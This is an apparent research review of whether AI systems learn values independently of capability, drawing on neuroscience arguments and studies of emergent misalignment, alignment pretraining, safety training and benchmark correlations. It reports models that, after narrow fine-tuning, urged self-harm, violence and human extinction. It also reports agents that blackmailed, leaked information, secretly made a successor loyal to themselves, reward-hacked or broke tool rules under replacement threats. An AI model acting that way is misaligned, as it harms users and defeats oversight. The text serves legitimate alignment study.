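If people need something beyond general learning to care about others, the genome has to supply it. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that it can't do so by building in values about learned concepts. The cortex, which contains most of what a person learns, probably starts out in a largely random state, so the genome can't specify in advance where a concept such as "my friend is in danger" will form or how it will be encoded. The genome can connect a reward to signals that arrive along fixed nerves, such as a sweet taste or perhaps the sight of a cute face, but it can't reward the thought of helping a friend because it has no way to detect that thought.

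One objection is that concepts might form in roughly the same place in everybody's brain. Turner replies that people blind from birth use their brain areas very differently from sighted people. A circuit wired to the place where sighted people hold the concept of a person would probably miss it in blind people, yet blind people care about others too. Turner first put the chance that the genome can detect several interesting kinds of thought below 4%, then at 8%, then at 3%. In 2024 he raised it to 30%, after the invention of gradient routing, a method that confines chosen kinds of learning to chosen parts of a neural network. Evolution might have found a similar method.

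Turner and Quintin Pope conclude that human values come mostly from simple reward circuits and general learning. A baby might find warmth, food and smiling faces rewarding, and learn to value the people who provide them. As the child's concepts improve, it gets a better idea of what is good for those people, and this idea starts to guide its choices. Pope thinks this process is not very complex and resembles how neural networks already learn.

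### The case for innate social drives

Steven Byrnes, whose research on AI safety draws on neuroscience, agrees that most of the cortex learns from scratch and that the genome can't point directly to learned concepts. But he thinks people have specific innate social drives, which depend on older structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. He expects a general learner without such drives to become competent and callous.

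Byrnes also suggests how the genome could influence the way people react to thoughts about others. When somebody understands that a friend is in pain, they may briefly feel a faint version of the pain. That feeling produces a signal in a predictable place in the brain, and an innate circuit could respond to it by making the friend's pain unpleasant to think about. The genome would not need to specify where the brain stores the concept of a friend.

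Strictly speaking, these drives are part of a person's reward function and not an inductive bias, but general intelligence still does not supply them. Turner and Pope also accept that some rewards are innate. They disagree with Byrnes mainly about how specific those rewards have to be, and the two views lead to different predictions.

| Case | Simple rewards and general learning | Specific social drives |
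|---|---|---|
| A child with normal basic rewards but no special social circuits | A caring upbringing usually produces a caring adult | The child learns how people work but does not care about them |
| Children from very different cultures | Their values vary with what they experience | The details vary, but the same basic social concerns return |
| Brain circuits | A few broad ones, for things like touch, pain and faces | Some whose loss removes concern for others but leaves other rewards intact |
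| An AI system that learns from people | Fairly simple rewards and the right experience could go a long way | Developers have to discover the drives and build something equivalent |

The Iowa patients and the psychopathic offenders don't fit neatly into the first or third row, because they have other problems too. The patients had trouble planning and learning from losses, and psychopathy also involves impulsiveness and weak responses to stress. Turner and Pope could attribute both groups' lack of concern to a fault in general reward learning, and Byrnes could attribute it to a social drive that is damaged or disconnected from the cortex.

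Even a perfectly selective loss would not show how much information the missing part contained. Cutting one wire can silence a radio, but the wire is not most of the radio's design. The genome sets only a very loose upper limit on that information. Its roughly 3 billion base pairs hold at most two bits each, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. If a thousandth of that encoded social drives, that would be 6 million bits, over 2,000 times the 2,700 bits needed to specify a weighted blend of 100 known concepts. But a circuit that simply made smiling faces rewarding might need only a tiny fraction of those 6 million bits.

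We can't determine the size of the addition from normal development either. Almost every child has a human genome and grows up among adults who have human values and reward the child for sharing them, so both views predict that most children will come to care about people. The Iowa patients' siblings grew up in the same homes and turned out well, so the brain clearly matters, but this doesn't show which of its features are essential. To find out, researchers would have to remove the suspected social drives from some children and leave their other rewards, general learning and upbringing unchanged. This would be unethical, but developers can change an AI system's rewards and training data separately.

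## What training experiments show about changing values and capability separately

Developers can train two copies of a language model identically except for part of the data, then measure what each copy can do and what it tends to do. Some of the most revealing experiments teach a model a bad habit in one subject and then test it in others.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. They have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice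 and even unpopular tastes in art and music.

The effect depends on inductive bias, as in the egg example. If every training example is a medical question with a bad answer, the rules "give bad medical advice" and "give bad advice" fit the data equally well. None of the examples are about money, so how the model answers a question about money depends on which rule its inductive bias favors. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the broad effect.

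Soligo and colleagues then tried to find out why models prefer the broad rule. They fine-tuned a model on about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

Getting the model to learn only the narrow rule was surprisingly hard. The researchers tried adding good advice on other subjects, much as moving the coin in a few levels taught the CoinRun agent to seek the coin. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. When they diluted the bad advice enough to remove the general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so it had hardly learned the narrow rule either.

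A penalty on changes elsewhere did work. The researchers trained the model to minimise

(loss on bad medical advice) + β × (KL divergence from the original model on other subjects).

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized in training. With a large β, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a smaller β, the model sometimes seemed well behaved outside medicine, but broad misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the change that fine-tuning had made. The model had still learned to be broadly misaligned, and the penalty had only kept the effects too weak to notice.

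### Why the broad rule wins

Since a model can learn either rule, Soligo and colleagues were able to compare the two solutions directly for three kinds of fine-tuning. These ranged from adding a single list of numbers to the model's internal state to training a larger set of extra parameters.

They call a solution efficient if it achieves a low training loss with a small change to the model. To measure this, they rescaled each learned change to a range of sizes and recorded the loss at each size. The general solution usually needed a smaller change. It also had a lower loss on the medical training data when each solution was scaled to its own best size.

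To measure stability, they added noise to the learned change x, replacing it with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y,

where y is noise at right angles to x, and ε sets the amount of noise. With ε = 0.1, for example, 99.5% of the original change remains. At every noise level, the loss of the narrow solution rose more than the loss of the general one. The researchers also took models that had learned the narrow rule, removed the penalty and continued training on the same medical data. The models drifted back to the general solution.

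It is odd that the general solution should fit medical data better, since both solutions give bad medical advice. One possible explanation is that the narrow model has to check whether a question is medical before it gives a bad answer, and sometimes gets this wrong. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the training text, so it punishes a confident miss severely. Suppose the general model gives every bad answer a probability of 0.5. The narrow model gives 0.6 when it recognises the question as medical, but 0.001 in the 5% of cases where it does not. The narrow model gives the training answers a higher probability on average (0.57), but its loss is worse:

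0.95 × (−ln 0.6) + 0.05 × (−ln 0.001) ≈ 0.83, compared with −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69.

The figures are invented. Language models are also very good at recognizing medical questions, so it is unclear why the check would fail so often. It may matter more that a change of character applies to every input, so the model doesn't have to learn when to apply it. The general solution also had more influence on how the model handled text like its pretraining data. This suggests that pretraining had already formed something like a concept of a bad character, which fine-tuning could reuse with little change. To make the model bad only about medicine, fine-tuning would have to add a condition to that concept.

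### Trading accuracy for simplicity

In these experiments, the broad rule fitted the training data better than the narrow one. The warning in *You Are What You Eat* that a wrong solution can win even when it fits worse comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks. For a Bayesian learner, the score of a solution is approximately

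nL + λ log n,

where the lowest score wins and the logarithm is natural. Here n is the number of training examples, and L is the average loss per example. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures the solution's complexity. It is low when many nearby settings of the parameters work almost as well, so that the solution lies in a broad basin and not at the bottom of a narrow hole.

Suppose a simple but misaligned solution has a loss that is higher by ΔL and a complexity that is lower by Δλ than the intended solution. The learner prefers the misaligned solution as long as

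n ΔL < Δλ log n, or equivalently n / log n < Δλ / ΔL.

If the misaligned solution's loss is 0.001 higher per example and its λ is 10 lower, the right-hand side is 10,000. The misaligned solution is then favored until there are about 117,000 examples.

| Examples | Penalty for worse fit (0.001 × n) | Advantage for simplicity (10 × log n) | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 69 | Misaligned, by 68 |
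| 10,000 | 10 | 92 | Misaligned, by 82 |
| 117,000 | 117 | 117 | About even |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 138 | Intended, by 862 |

These margins are natural logarithms of odds, so a lead of 82 makes the misaligned solution more than 10³⁵ times as probable. The intended solution still becomes more probable with enough data, because the penalty for a worse fit grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the advantage for simplicity grows only with its logarithm. The labels here are correct and the learner goes wrong because it has too few, whereas in the earlier example with 10,000 labels, the labels contained systematic errors and adding more made matters worse.

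The theory shows how correct training data could produce wrong values, but not how often that happens. The formula is an approximation for large n, and it describes Bayesian inference, while developers train networks by repeated small adjustments. The paper cites one suggestive experiment, in which small networks learned to fit straight-line relationships. They first approached a simple solution and then moved to a more complex one with a lower loss, as the formula would predict. In that case, the simple solution generalised, and the complex one had memorised the training tasks. Nobody has measured λ for human values or for a plausible shortcut to them.

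The formula also does not fit the medical experiment well. The general solution already had the lower loss, and its smaller size suggests, but does not prove, that it was also simpler. If it was, both terms of the formula favoured it, and more data of the same kind would not have led the model to learn the narrow solution instead. Developers would have needed different data or a penalty like the one Soligo and colleagues used.

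### Doubts about emergent misalignment

The misalignment caused by such training spreads unevenly, so calling the model "generally evil" would be an exaggeration. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) could partly predict where it would spread. They used 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each prompt was from the average representation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with about −0.07 before fine-tuning.

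The correlation of −0.73 overstates how predictable individual answers are, because the researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of the network that gave the best result, but many other layers showed the same pattern. For the three advice datasets, prompts close to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which may give a model more room to say something harmful. Open-endedness can't explain the result for insecure code, where the researchers found no such tendency.

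Both the content and the format of training data affect how misaligned a model becomes. When Li and colleagues changed the format, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also dispute a claim by Soligo and colleagues that models fine-tuned on different datasets converge on the same internal direction for misalignment. The directions from medical and financial advice were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 would mean identical directions), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice even made that model more misaligned. There may therefore be several bad characters for fine-tuning to draw on, rather than a single internal direction that controls whether a model is good or evil.

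Some reported results depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice and reproduced emergent misalignment. At first, a few dozen safe examples seemed to reverse it permanently. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, the rapid reversal largely disappeared, and further training on risky advice could misalign the model again. Internal changes that earlier researchers had linked to the onset of misalignment also did not consistently occur with it. These findings weaken the claim that misalignment is easy to reverse more than they weaken the evidence for emergent misalignment itself.

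How a model behaves after fine-tuning also depends on what it was like before. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal responses to questions before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. These predictions explained 20–50% of the variation between questions. Alignment scores after fine-tuning also correlated at about 0.3 with those of the pretrained model, which had not yet learned to be a safe assistant. Part of the misalignment may therefore be old behaviour that returns as fine-tuning erodes what the model learned in post-training. Another explanation is that the model adopts a bad character, and both could be true.

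Zhang and colleagues also looked for a better-behaved solution by varying how the learning rate (the size of each training step) changed over time. With the one model and dataset they tried, no run combined an equally low training loss with much better general behaviour. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues' finding that ordinary training leads to the broad solution unless something counteracts this tendency.

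Finally, a model can give a harmful answer because training has damaged its abilities. If it tells someone to mix two dangerous chemicals, the answer may reflect harmful intent or lost knowledge that they react. Domingues and colleagues point out that the usual test, a single misalignment rate from at most a few dozen questions, may not distinguish these causes. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 items on eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. It excludes items on the subject of the training data, and it measures capability and coherence separately. Across eight models and 13 datasets, they found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could misbehave in very different ways.

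They also fine-tuned models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no rise in bad behaviour. This makes it unlikely that fine-tuning itself, or the wording of the test prompts, caused most of the effect. Zhang and colleagues got a less clear-cut result with real answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The most down-voted answers caused more misalignment than the most up-voted ones, but the up-voted ones still caused some.

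The effect still holds after these criticisms, but in a more modest form. It is a problem for developers who want to change one tendency at a time, even if all their examples are good, because they may not know which other tendencies will change too.

### Teaching good behaviour in pretraining

When a developer improves a model's values without changing its capabilities, training may have taught the model a value that it had no means of acting on before, which would be independent learning. Or training may have selected one of several traits that the model had already formed while learning to predict text. Selection can take little training, but it works only if capability training has formed a suitable trait.

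Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the data from the start of training. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they used ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, lectures and stories, in which AI systems faced a serious choice. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

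The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can give the successor the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Training data | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
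| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones, and the improvement extended to scenarios the documents did not cover. It also persisted after all the models went through the same post-training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

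The improvement came with a small drop in capability. The average score on seven tests was 49% for the ordinary model and 45–47% for models trained on the good documents, depending on when the documents appeared in training. Some scores fell further, such as from 66% to 55% on a test of common sense about physical objects when the documents were present throughout training. But each version was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

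Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only in a final stage. These came to about 500 million tokens, roughly a thousandth of the text the model had already been trained on. After post-training, this version chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% of the version that had seen such documents throughout. So little text could hardly have taught a model from scratch what deception and loyalty are. The model more likely had these concepts already, and the documents mostly taught it which behaviour to expect of an AI assistant.

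Even that may overstate what the model adopted. It answered multiple-choice questions about fictional situations, and a model could do well by learning that the AI in such stories picks the decent option. The treatment also failed to prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained models on data that was bad in a narrow way.

OpenAI's study of alignment midtraining shows how far this selection extends in a more capable model. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on the good documents from Tice and colleagues and another on the bad ones, using about 340 million tokens for each. A third copy was trained on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

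The copies did not differ significantly on tests of science and programming, so the documents changed some answers about AI behaviour without a visible loss of capability. But the effect, as described earlier, faded on less similar tests, and on the chat tests the copies trained on either kind of document scored at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On a benchmark about sustained concern for people's well-being, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AI did best. The researchers suggest that both kinds of document may have made AI alignment more prominent to the model, which could have helped it learn good behaviour later.

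Reasoning training had a larger effect than the choice of documents. Scores on nearly all the chat tests rose as it continued, even though it was meant only to improve capability. This experiment therefore offers little support for the idea that values are learned independently of capability, and it suggests that the selection was shallow. It doesn't clearly refute Tice and colleagues, because it also used a different type of post-training and gave the model the documents without ordinary text mixed in.

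### Protecting capability during safety training

Safety training often makes a model worse at other things, and developers call this loss the alignment tax. If Φ is a model's score on general tests, the tax is

Φ(before safety training) − Φ(after safety training).

An alignment tax might mean that good values and capability conflict, or only that the training is clumsy. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to reduce the tax, and the results help distinguish these explanations.

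Training changes a model in small steps. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so an ordinary step moves the parameters in the opposite direction. For a small step Δθ, the change in a capability loss with gradient g is approximately g · Δθ. If the step is at right angles to g, this product is zero, and the capability should barely change. Sun and colleagues therefore estimate the gradients for a few general abilities from small samples of data. They remove from each safety step any part that lies along those gradients:

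new safety gradient = g_safe − U(Uᵀ g_safe),

where the columns of U are directions at right angles to one another that together cover the capability gradients.

In a model with two parameters, suppose the capability gradient lies along (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (3, 4). The method removes the 3, which is the part of the safety gradient shared with the capability gradient, and keeps (0, 4). A step along the new gradient still reduces the safety loss, at 16/25, or 64%, of the original rate, and leaves capability unchanged to a first approximation. If the safety gradient were (3, 0), nothing would remain, and the method could not improve safety. The method also removes the shared part when it would have helped both safety and capability.

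In practice, enough of the safety gradient remained to be useful. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, after two stages of safety training. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Before | Ordinary safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Following precise instructions | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
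| Short factual questions | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Broad academic knowledge | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

Ordinary training badly damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. The projection prevented almost all of this damage, although academic knowledge fell slightly more than with ordinary training. The projection worked less well on a Llama model. It restored only part of the model's ability to follow instructions, and the model scored 94.5 for resisting harmful requests, compared with 99.9 after ordinary safety training.

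The method protects only the abilities that developers choose to measure. When Sun and colleagues used data about helpfulness alone, the Qwen model still lost much of its accuracy on factual questions, and adding data about truthfulness fixed this. They also had to keep re-estimating the capability gradients, because old estimates stopped working as the model changed. The mathematical guarantee applies only to small steps and the chosen losses.

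This is the best evidence among these studies that developers can change behaviour and capability separately during training, since changing the direction of the training steps removed much of the capability loss. It isn't evidence that models learn values and capability independently, because these models had already learned to follow instructions and could presumably recognise many harmful requests. The 10,000 safety examples made them act on that ability more reliably. Refusing harmful requests is also a small part of human values.

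### What automated researchers could select

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers the clearest case of selection. AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying each for about 30 minutes on a single chip and building on one another's results.

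The researchers measured success by the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

An earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's starting score and 1.0. For example, a model that went from 0.40 to 0.88 would have closed 80% of the gap. The figure was highest for reward hacking and lowest for sycophancy, defined here as giving in to a user's stated belief. For all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. Variety was important, as in CoinRun, because the improvement did not generalise when agents optimised a single benchmark.

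The rules forbade agents from training a model to imitate a stronger one. Instead, 74% of the methods used the model's own outputs. For sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The models could therefore already produce the desired behaviour, and training made it more common. Chen and colleagues also excluded cases where a model originally scored below 5% on a test, because it might have lacked the necessary capability. As a result, the study can't show whether the same methods would work on a model that had not yet formed the trait.

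The loss in capability was larger than the headline result suggests. The agents had to discard any method that clearly damaged general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following, but with only 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 percentage points to count as clear. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but if the cases were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only about one time in a thousand. The cases weren't fully independent, since some used the same model and all used the same questions, but a real loss still seems likely. A projection like Sun and colleagues' might reduce it.

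Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet. It made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours, and its best dataset had only about 2,400 examples. The model trained on that dataset scored 65% on an automated test of all ten behaviours. This was close to the 72% scored by the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Published training recipes for other models have used far more data. For example, the recipe for Tülu 3, an open model, used about 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

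So few examples could select among traits the model already had, but they could hardly teach it what deception or privacy is. The early version had also received some training on alignment-relevant data, so the 2,400 examples were not the only training behind its good behaviour. Sonnet optimised its data for the same kind of automated test that produced the final score, so the score may exaggerate how much the model improved in general. The researchers also did not check whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In OpenAI's experiment, such training changed the model's behaviour more than the choice of documents did.

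## Whether more capable models also behave better

Training experiments change one factor at a time, but only in a few models. Researchers can also compare the many language models that companies have released, which differ widely in ability. If learning human values requires only the biases that produce general intelligence, more capable models should behave better. If it also requires something that developers can leave out, capability alone should predict little about behaviour. If the general biases favour bad behaviour, models should behave worse as they become more capable, unless developers counteract the effect.

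The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. Researchers rank n models by capability, rank them again by behaviour, and write d for the difference between a model's two ranks. Without ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose the models that rank first to fifth in capability rank second, first, fourth, third and fifth in behaviour. Four models' ranks differ by 1 and the last model's ranks are the same, so the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × (5² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

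### Moral knowledge and moral conduct

Ren, Basart and colleagues ran this test on 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* (2024). To get a single number for capability, they started with each model's scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the scores on a common scale and took the weighted sum that varied most across models, called the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

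They then correlated this capability score with tests of safety and ethics, scored so that higher always means better behaviour.

| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computing power used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm to others in text adventure games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
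| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |

The average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks was about 0.68, so ETHICS tracked capability at least as closely as an ordinary capability test does. The other two results went in the opposite direction. If the 26 models were independent, a correlation beyond about 0.39 in either direction would arise by chance less than one time in 20.

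Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS tests knowledge, while the other two test propensities. This distinction fits the division between identifying values and adopting them, and resembles the gap between moral knowledge and conduct in psychopathy. The sycophancy result may arise simply because a model has to work out what the user believes before it can agree, and a more capable model does this better. If raters also reward agreement, training reinforces the use of that ability.

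But Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring, because intuition is a poor guide to which tests track capability. For example, TruthfulQA scores had a 0.81 correlation with capability, even though the test measures whether models repeat common misconceptions, which sounds like a tendency. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which tests how well chat models please human raters, probably because people prefer competent answers.

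Whether more capable models appear to behave better can depend even on the scoring formula. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, which is a modest form of honesty. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, while one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model scores better. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between calibration and accuracy when they used the Brier score, but 0.20 when they measured calibration error alone.

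### The same test on newer models

The models in that study are now old, and later comparisons have found weaker relationships. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured capability by averaging each model's scores on two tests of academic knowledge. They also put each model in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information, and recorded how often it did neither in about 100 decisions.

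Among the first 21 models, capability had a correlation of −0.45 with avoiding these acts. This is at most weak support for Ren and colleagues' result, because the 95% interval ran from about −0.85 to +0.09 and so included zero. Wang and colleagues then added 19 models, which had a correlation of +0.07 on their own. For all 40 models the correlation was −0.16, with an interval from −0.54 to +0.22, which also includes zero. The change between the two estimates could also be chance. The capability score was related to success at customer-service tasks, with a correlation of +0.60 among 20 of the original models.

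The result was different for jailbreak resistance, whose correlation with capability was +0.08 in the original models and +0.34 in the larger group, where the interval just excluded zero.

Wang and colleagues also looked within companies, where models are more likely to share training methods.

| Company or model family | Models | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | Capability and resisting jailbreaks |
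|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Weighted average | | −0.14 | +0.26 |

The averages are near zero, but they combine large positive and negative values, so they don't show that capability makes no difference within a company. The individual figures are also unreliable. With four models, two of the 24 possible orders give a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, so a perfect correlation like Mistral's would occur by chance one time in 12.

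Models with similar capability scores can behave very differently. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. This suggests that something besides general capability matters a great deal, and developers' training choices are an obvious candidate. But the capability score covers only academic knowledge, so it may miss differences in how well the models act as agents.

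A small sample has already misled Wang and colleagues once. One of their safety tests measured whether models recognise harmless behaviour in records of other agents, and another measured whether models avoid completing harmful tasks. In the first seven models the two tests seemed to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

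### Knowing the rule and breaking it

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is a test designed to remove differences in ability. An agent gets a task and two tools that are each supposed to complete it. One tool is safe, and the instructions forbid the other and describe the harm it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, which the agent learns it did not cause, so the agent can finish the task only by using the forbidden tool. Up to 12 messages then put the agent under growing pressure, for example from a deadline or a threat to replace it. The full benchmark has 5,874 such tasks in areas including cybersecurity and biosecurity.

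When Sehwag and colleagues asked whether the harmful tool was allowed, the models answered "no" over 99% of the time. Under pressure, their rates of using it ranged from 10.5% of scenarios (o3) to 79.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The average for the 12 models was 47%, compared with 19% without pressure. Ignorance of the rule can't explain these results. But some models' behavior depended heavily on the tool's name. When the researchers gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name and left the warnings unchanged, o4-mini's rate rose from 16% to 59%.

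The correlation between safety and general capability was about 0.10. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that the two are largely decoupled, but a sample of 12 models is too small to establish this. A standard approximation that treats the models as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.50 to +0.64. They also measured capability indirectly, using LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and those votes partly reflect style.

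### Successive models and safe advice

Comparing a company's newer models with its older ones removes some of the differences between companies. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) allows this comparison with 400 requests for help from fictional people whose circumstances rule out the obvious advice. In one, a doctoral student in the United States can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban she doesn't mention. A model that misses the ban may suggest steps that can't work or that put her at risk.

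Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. One score, which the paper calls "Capability", measures whether the person could follow the advice. "Feasibility" is a clearer name, since capability usually means something broader. A separate score measures how safe the advice would be to follow.

| Comparison | Feasibility | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.92 to 3.63 | 2.95 to 2.86 |
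| Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.02 to 3.63 | 2.80 to 2.91 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.75 to 4.17 | 2.59 to 3.08 |

The Claude and Gemini models became much better at giving usable advice, but their advice became little or no safer. The OpenAI models' advice did become safer, mostly because it was less likely to lead to physical harm such as injury or arrest. Its score for social harm, such as punishment by a family or employer, improved by only 0.23 points.

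Across all 15 models, safety rose with overall quality. In the published scores, safety has a rank correlation of about 0.87 with the paper's overall score, which excludes safety. Among the eight models with the best overall scores, the correlation is only about 0.14. Most of the relationship comes from weak models that do badly at everything. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because correlations shrink when the models in a group are similar. Still, researchers could reach opposite conclusions from the same data depending on whether they study all the models or only the leading ones.

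Scores for safe advice also reflect a mix of knowledge and values. A model may recommend calling the police because it lacks the knowledge that they would detain the user, or because it gives too little weight to that danger, which is closer to a lack of care. A vague answer can score well too, since it recommends nothing dangerous.

### Tests that disagree about good behaviour

All these comparisons assume that a safety test measures a property that models have to different degrees. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined that assumption in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by what their designers meant to test, such as reasoning, bias or refusal of harmful requests, and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked models similarly.

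Capability tests generally ranked models in similar orders. Safety tests often agreed only weakly with one another, and some pairs ranked models in nearly opposite orders. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to one another, and the relationship with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

One explanation is that some tests measure the wrong thing. A widely used bias test says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, asks who is strong, and counts "not answerable" as correct. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on this test was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests. In one analysis, sharing a format predicted agreement between two tests about twice as strongly as sharing a subject.

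Desai and colleagues add that weak agreement between tests does not prove that the tests are bad, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that need not correlate. For example, models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so tests of refusal and over-refusal tend to rank them in opposite orders. One would expect this if a propensity such as refusal should stay between a lower and an upper limit. A correlation between capability and refusal can't show whether more capable models are closer to that range.

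### Working out what a user wants

Dai, He and colleagues (2026) tested identification more directly in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, by checking whether 14 models could find out what somebody wants. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical description of an agent that must act without seeing the full state of its environment. Here, the hidden part is the user's task.

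A language model plays a user who knows the task but starts with a vague request, such as asking for something to keep a child busy when the real aim is to buy a particular toy excavator. The assistant can ask questions for up to 15 turns before it commits to a task. The researchers separately ask it to rank 15 candidate tasks, one of which is correct, and it succeeds if it ranks the correct one first when it commits.

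Choosing one candidate from 15 takes slightly less than four bits, far fewer than the 20 bits needed to pick out one concept in a million. Yet on average the models recovered the intended task only 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in coding. Guessing would succeed about 7% of the time.

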